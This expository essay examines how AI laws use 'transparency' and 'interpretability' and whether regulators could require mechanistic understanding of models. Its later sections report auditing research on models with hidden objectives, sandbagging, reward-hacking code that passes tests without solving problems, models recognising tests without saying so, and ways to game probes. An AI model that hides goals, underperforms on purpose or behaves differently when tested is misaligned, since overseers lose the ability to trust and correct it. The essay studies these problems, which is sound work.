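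The complaint is somewhat stronger for interpretability, which has no comparable legal history. Even so, NIST took the term's meaning from psychology, and Article 13 uses only the ordinary verb "interpret".

Lawyers and researchers also want transparency for different reasons. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argue that researchers in explainable AI treat it as an end in itself and as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a means to accountability and other values. They think the law can't avoid distorting technical concepts. Their example is causation, because not everything that counts as a cause in science counts as one in law. A driver's parents are among the causes of a crash, since without them there would have been no driver, but no court would hold them liable.

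Gyevnar and colleagues also distinguish trustworthy systems from accountable ones. A trustworthy system gives people good reasons to accept its output, and an accountable one lets them assign blame if the output is wrong. Mechanistic findings could help provide those reasons, but assigning blame depends heavily on records of who did what.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent pays the same €40,000 claim twice. The logs show that the agent asked for approval before the second payment and that a manager approved it four seconds later. An investigator can question the manager and ask why the insurer let staff approve large payments with one click. A circuit for the agent's decision would reveal nothing about the manager. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly predicts that, for agents that take many steps, compliance will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than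 on presenting the agent's chain of thought.

The customer in this example doesn't need a circuit either. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability research to be used more, list "high-level rationale in human terms" as the kind of output that suits end users.

This defence has limits. Gyevnar and colleagues discuss a warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that a right to explanation could become an illusion. Companies might keep making poor decisions as long as they gave people some explanation, even one useless for challenging the outcome. Logs are also better for assigning blame than for preventing the next accident. They show that the agent paid one claim twice, but not whether it would do the same in untested circumstances.

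### Two meanings, weak duties and misled readers

Critics of legal language often run together three problems that can occur separately:

- **A word has two meanings.** NIST and many researchers use "interpretability" differently, but a reader who checks the definition can avoid confusion.
- **A duty is weak.** SB 53 doesn't require developers to understand their models, and it never mentions interpretability. Clearer vocabulary wouldn't make it any stronger.
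- **A reader overrates a duty because of the word.** Someone sees "transparent" or "interpret" in a law and assumes that it requires what a researcher would mean.

Several recent papers describe the AI Act as more demanding than it is. Orgad and colleagues, many of them specialists in interpretability, cite it as an example of regulation that requires interpretability. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Vector Institute in Toronto, states that the Act "explicitly requires transparency and explainability" and calls it "proposed" a year after it became law. Pathak presents the scoring system described above as a way to comply with Article 13.

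| Source | How it describes the Act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | It "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems" | Article 86, the only article they cite, requires deployers to explain certain decisions to affected people who ask |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | Providers must make systems "interpretable by users and affected parties" | Article 13 requires providers to enable deployers to interpret the output; it doesn't cover affected people |
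| Pathak | Since 2 August 2026, systems "must explain individual decisions on demand" | Article 13 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and doesn't require explanations on demand |

These mistakes differ in size and cause. Orgad and colleagues are partly right, because Article 86 creates a right to an explanation. But that right applies to deployers' decisions, and a reader could wrongly infer that developers must explain how their models work. Pathak's date was correct until the 2026 amendment, so vocabulary didn't cause that error. Pathak's example may not be covered either, because Annex III's entry on credit assessment excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

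Other publications give the same impression. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) tells companies that there is "hardly any way around explainable AI" if they want to ensure transparency, and then that the Act explicitly demands transparency. Each statement is defensible, but together they suggest that the Act demands explainable AI. The headline of *Beyond the Black Box*, a Raconteur article for business readers, refers to a new "explainability" rule.

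Scholars have disagreed about explainability requirements since the Commission's proposal. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) found "explainability obligations" in it, although one of them only required a system to be explainable enough for someone to assess its compliance. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) says there was arguably no such obligation, even for high-risk systems. Panigutti and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper partly because some people argued that transparent models would have to replace black boxes.

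*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local ones, which explain a single output. The proposal required global explanations in great detail, through documentation and instructions, but dealt with local ones only indirectly. Someone who read "explanation" as local would therefore expect much more than the text required.

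Recital 27 of the Act's final text mentions explainability, although *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) states that the Act doesn't refer to it at all. The word appears in a summary of non-binding ethical principles, one of which is transparency. The recital creates no duty, but it gives some support to people who connect explainability with transparency.

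Careful readings are still common. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) separates the provider's documentation, the provider's instructions and the deployer's explanations to affected people. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) quotes Article 13 almost word for word. It then argues that some rankings of factors by importance can't satisfy the article, because retraining the same model can change which of two closely related factors, such as age and years of experience, ranks first. The paper labels this legal argument as its own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed.

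These examples show that some readers overrate the Act, but they don't show how many do or prove that the wording caused the mistakes. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that researchers in explainable AI have repeatedly used the GDPR's "right to explanation" to justify their design choices, while lawyers disputed whether it existed. A legal requirement makes a research method seem more important and a compliance tool easier to sell, so some writers have a reason to prefer the stronger reading. More precise wording might not have changed their minds.

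The legal meanings seem to have done researchers little harm. Thinking the duties are stricter than they are is more harmful, because people who believe the law already requires developers to understand their models have less reason to ask for such a rule. A buyer might also assume that an authority has checked something when none has.

Edelman's work suggests that a misreading of the law can also become partly true. In 1992, she and two co-authors found that personnel professionals and lawyers had exaggerated the threat of wrongful dismissal lawsuits in the United States, which encouraged employers to adopt protective procedures. If companies buy explanation tools because consultants tell them the AI Act requires them, regulators may come to expect those tools from everyone. Companies would then have to explain more in practice than the Act's drafters chose to require, but only in the ways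 the tools allow.

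## Could regulators demand mechanistic understanding?

None of the laws and standards in the earlier sections explicitly requires a developer to give a mechanistic account of its model. Legislators could add such a duty, but they would first have to decide what a developer must do to meet it.

### Three possible duties

| Duty | Possible wording | What a developer might file |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour | "Identify the mechanism that makes the model refuse to help with biological weapons" | A circuit, with the experiments that support it |
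| Rule out a danger | "Show that the model has no hidden objective" | The results of a search through its internals |
| Disclose research | "State how you studied the model's internals and what you found" | A report, which could be one sentence long |

Ruling out a danger would improve safety the most, but it is also the hardest task. A model can pass ordinary tests by recognising that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept such tests as evidence of bias or of a dangerous capability that a model displays. But they argue that showing a model has no hidden objective requires evidence from inside the model.

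Even that evidence might not be enough, because a hidden objective could be among the concepts researchers have not found. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features (patterns of activations that correspond to concepts) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. On those figures, the search had covered at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

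Agents are even harder to understand. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a full mechanistic understanding of agents that carry out long tasks is far beyond current methods, but narrower targets, such as the circuits that lead a model to follow harmful instructions, are realistic in the near term.

A duty to explain one behaviour at a time would fit those narrower targets. It would work only if the explanation didn't depend too much on who produced it.

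### Whether two analysts would file the same explanation

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this for the EU AI Act's technical documentation. Annex IV requires providers to describe a high-risk system's general logic, and they could choose to include a circuit.

The experiment used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, and a task that interpretability researchers often study. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Mahale's procedure was:

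1. Choose a combination of settings for the analysis, using only options from published software.
2. Search the model's 32,491 internal connections for a circuit that performs the task.
3. Use a fixed program to turn the circuit into a short statement for the file, such as "early layers, distributed". The first part identifies the layers that matter most, and the second describes the circuit's size.
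4. Repeat with every other combination and compare the statements.

There were 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a statement. In the rest, no circuit passed the test for acceptance.

Mahale measured disagreement with a flip rate, the probability that two different analyses chosen at random give different statements. If *N* is the number of analyses, and *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers that gave each statement, then

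*F* = 1 − [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five blame the early layers for a mistake, three blame the middle layers and two blame the late layers. The flip rate is

*F* = 1 − (5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 28/90 ≈ 0.69.

If a regulator hired two of the ten at random, they would disagree 69% of the time.

Mahale also proposed a rule for when a statement is "filable", or stable enough to put in a regulatory file. The most common statement must account for at least 1 − *α* of the analyses, where *α* is the amount of disagreement the regulator tolerates. With *α* = 0.2, the required share is 0.8. The most common statement in the example has a share of only 0.5, so it fails.

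In the real experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with a share of 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers, and an honest analyst could have filed either statement.

Requiring everyone to make one of the choices in the same way would not have solved the problem:

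| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging how well a circuit performs | 4 | 59.4% |
| Way of switching off parts of the model | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used in the search | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Way of altering prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

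Much of the disagreement came from the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set before running the experiment.

The circuits themselves had little in common, which suggests that the analysts were not just describing one mechanism in different ways. The median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections. Two circuits also tended to get different examples right, with hardly more overlap than chance would produce.

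### How far the result reaches

Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate for the full statement was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. So the search had found some real information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

The 73.2% figure also depends on how Mahale counted. Every combination of settings had equal weight, although experts might consider some better than others. One of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the statements, because the other three usually rejected every circuit.

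The biggest limitation is that Mahale studied one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026. Larger models have more components, which gives analysts more room to disagree, but the circuits in those models could also be more stable.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) offers a little evidence for the second possibility. It found that small changes to the input altered a model's explanation 44% less often in models with 70 billion parameters than in models with 7 billion. However, these explanations weren't circuits, and the paper varied the input rather than the analyst's settings.

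*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a more stable method, which leaves out uncertain components and can prove that a circuit will stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. This would help an auditor who worried that a few unusual prompts had shaped the result. But the sample of prompts caused very little of the disagreement in Mahale's experiment, so a provider with a certified circuit could still get a different circuit by changing the metric.

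### What auditors have found inside models

Studies of models' internals have been more useful for finding problems. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to discover what it is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this aim.

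Amodei reported that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Seth and Sankarapu note that the teams with those tools did better than a team that lacked both the tools and access to the data, so it is hard to know how much the tools contributed.

Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to solving it. The rates may be lower for an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents.

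In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent examined a model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by talking to the model. Anyone who doubted the finding could have repeated the conversation without knowing anything about activations. Because leads can be checked this way, the instability that Mahale found matters less in an investigation, where a wrong lead wastes some time, than in a regulatory file, where a wrong explanation could stay for years.

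Results on larger sets of models have been mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, all based on a model with 70 billion parameters, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then asked an AI investigator to identify each behaviour:

- With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.
- With the best black-box tool, in which another model wrote varied texts for the target to continue, it succeeded 58% of the time.
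- On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On the models with the strongest training against confessing, those tools made the results slightly worse.

The task was difficult partly because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't always understand the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Its features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator mostly asked general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable model might have made better use of the same tools.

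Auditors did worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. In the first phase, they classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, were more promising than black-box methods but also produced false positives.

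Auditors have done better with models that don't hide their intentions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person and an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

Researchers have also reported findings from models that companies released. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, describes a method that translates activations into readable text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed that the model had recognised tests without saying so in its output. Together with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, this is good evidence that examining a model's internals can reveal things that its outputs don't.

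But a developer whose method finds a hidden objective only 42% of the time could not honestly claim to have ruled one out.

### Disclosure before mandates

In his 2025 essay, Amodei opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internals "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what a law should require them to do. He wanted them to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were acting more responsibly.

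Later evidence mostly supports his caution about mandates. If specialists can't agree on a circuit for one task in GPT-2 small, a legislator would have trouble writing a fair test of whether a company has explained a frontier model.

His proposal for disclosure has made less progress. Anthropic supported the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but a developer can comply with California's law without disclosing whether it has ever examined its model's activations.

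Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would affect, and he wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. A disclosure rule might therefore favor Anthropic over competitors that do less of this research. Those competitors could respond by doing more, so this isn't a reason to reject the rule.

By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable. His list of requirements doesn't include interpretability, so a developer might pass the tests without understanding its model. Testers could presumably still use evidence from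 the model's internals to assess loss of control.

### Standards before certification

Lan and colleagues want researchers to agree on how to audit mechanistic findings before anyone relies on them in safety-critical settings. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how small neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third study concluded that each was partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison.

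They also describe an imaginary audit of a medical model that labels patients as urgent or non-urgent. In it, researchers claim to have found the components that make the model choose "urgent", because patching them raises the probability of that label. When the auditors compare "urgent" with "non-urgent", some of those components no longer seem to matter.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20%, but also raises the probability of "non-urgent" from 20% to 60%. The first metric has doubled. The second is the difference between the model's scores for the two labels, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

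before: ln(0.10/0.20) ≈ −0.69  
after: ln(0.20/0.60) ≈ −1.10.

By this measure, the patch has moved the model further towards "non-urgent". An auditor who relied on the first metric would have approved a misleading explanation.

Mahale's results support the call for standards, since the metric was the most influential of the seven choices. They also suggest that a standard would have to cover several choices. If it fixed all seven, everyone using the same software would get the same circuit, but that agreement would not show the circuit was correct.

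Lan and colleagues recommend checking that methods are correct by trying them on networks whose mechanisms are already known. One benchmark, InterpBench, provides 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. A method that failed on these would be a poor choice for a regulatory file. Success on such simple networks would be encouraging, but the method could still fail on a frontier model.

Lan and colleagues argue for setting standards now, though some researchers think it is too early. They say that general techniques such as activation patching will probably last, and that the field may become too large and varied to organise if it waits. They want the guidelines to remain open to revision, and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study is right. Changing guidelines might frustrate a regulator, because a company needs to know which version applies on the day it files.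 The proposal also depends on an online platform where researchers would share and criticise results, and Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited its users.

### Access for outside evaluators

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) put access first. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, they argue that the American AI industry is blocking the access that interpretability research needs. They point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research system that lets people remotely run experiments on the internals of large models.

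Orgad and colleagues also point out that the frontier models of most concern are often closed to this kind of research. The EU Code of Practice already calls for evaluators to have access to activations where appropriate, and a law could make this access a firmer right.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that shows what evaluators could do with more access. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons. Besides ordinary test results, it would supply:

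- a probe that can tell from the activations whether a prompt should trigger a refusal
- a patching experiment that identifies components the model needs in order to refuse
- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern or circuit appeared during safety training.

An outside evaluator would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, with minimum scores set in advance and a fixed computing budget. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the results.

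This requirement would be much harder to satisfy with a well-written document than most of the duties in the earlier sections. Because the three kinds of evidence are different, a mistake in one might also make it conflict with another. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of the pilot are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching experiments on models with more than 405 billion parameters are not yet feasible in secure environments.

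The pilot would help less with the problem that motivates it. The proposal excludes claims that evaluators can't check against examples. Evaluators can check a claim about refusals with a set of prompts, but the claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to check this way.

Access also doesn't guarantee success. The auditors in the UK game could read the models' activations and had 160 hours of working time for the first phase, but still got four of the five models wrong. The case for access is that it lets evaluators follow up a suspicion and check a company's account for themselves. Lawmakers could require access without first deciding which interpretability method is best. The main drawback is a greater risk of theft.

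### Holding models back until people understand them

A stricter law could keep a model off the market until its developer understood it well enough. Amodei expressed the worry behind this idea in 2025, when he said he expected systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He suggested export controls on advanced chips rather than a ban, partly so that democratic countries could use some of their lead over China to improve interpretability first.

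The argument for waiting is strongest if a mistake could be irreversible. Ordinary tests can't rule out a hidden objective, and current searches of a model's internals often miss one. If such an objective could lead to a catastrophe, it seems reasonable to put the burden on the developer to prove that the model is safe.

Regulators would find it difficult to decide how much understanding is enough. Researchers still lack a stable account of how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, and hardly anyone thinks that model is too dangerous to release. A law that required a full mechanistic explanation would therefore ban nearly every language model, including harmless ones.

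In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. Society judges most technologies by whether they work reliably under real conditions. Many effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers, don't require anyone to look inside the model.

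This is a good objection to requiring complete understanding, but it is less convincing for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the results may not show how it behaves in real conditions. Seth and Sankarapu add that regulators of aircraft and medical devices know much more about how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what the products can do.

A narrower law could use evidence from a model's internals without demanding full understanding. For example, if an audit found that a model was concealing its actions, the law could require the developer to investigate and fix the problem before release. This would work with existing methods because it depends on finding a problem, which they can sometimes do. The law would also need to avoid penalising companies for looking for problems.

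### Whether a mandate would produce paperwork

A duty to explain a model's behaviour would probably produce a lot of paperwork today. Suppose a company preferred to file the second-commonest statement in Mahale's experiment, which had a share of 28.5%. If it tried ten settings at random from those that produced a statement, the chance of getting the one it wanted at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.285)¹⁰ ≈ 96%.

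The company could file that result with its code and data, and an auditor who used the same settings would reproduce it exactly. The file would accurately describe what the company did but give little reason to believe the explanation.

Mahale's rule is meant to prevent this by requiring a company to declare all the defensible settings and report how many of them produce the same statement. But the company would still write the list of settings. In the example with ten analysts, it could find reasons to exclude the settings used by four of the five who disagreed with the most common statement. That statement's share would then rise from 5 out of 10 to 5 out of 6 (83%), and it would pass. A regulator or standards body would therefore need to control the list.

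If regulators required companies to rule out hidden objectives, failures could be harder to notice. A company could truthfully say "We searched the model's internals and found no hidden objective" after a month of careful work or an afternoon with a poor tool. Companies might also train models to pass the test. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could produce a model with a tidy internal pattern for the probe to find, even if that pattern had little to do with how the model behaves in use. They say the strongest objection to their proposal is that mechanistic evidence could become another form of weak assurance.

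A developer could also satisfy a disclosure rule by reusing one vague sentence for every model. A more useful rule would require the developer to report which version of the model it studied, which methods it used, what it found, which searches failed, and whether any finding changed its decision about release.

An early mandate could still help by creating demand for interpretability tools that work outside the laboratory. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers get too little reward for practical work and lack clear signals of success. But a mandate could also push researchers towards whatever is easiest to file with regulators, which would be a poor result while they are still deciding which methods to trust.

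Regulators could reduce that risk by testing the auditors as well as the models. Anthropic already uses auditing games to check its auditing methods, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models for others to use. A regulator could keep a private set of models with planted objectives and give them to a developer's audit team. The developer's report might then read: "We found no hidden objective in this model. With the same tools and the same amount of time, our team found 11 of the regulator's 20 planted objectives." Readers would then know that the search could easily have missed something. The detection rate for behaviours that emerge during ordinary training might be even lower, because planted ones may be easier to find.
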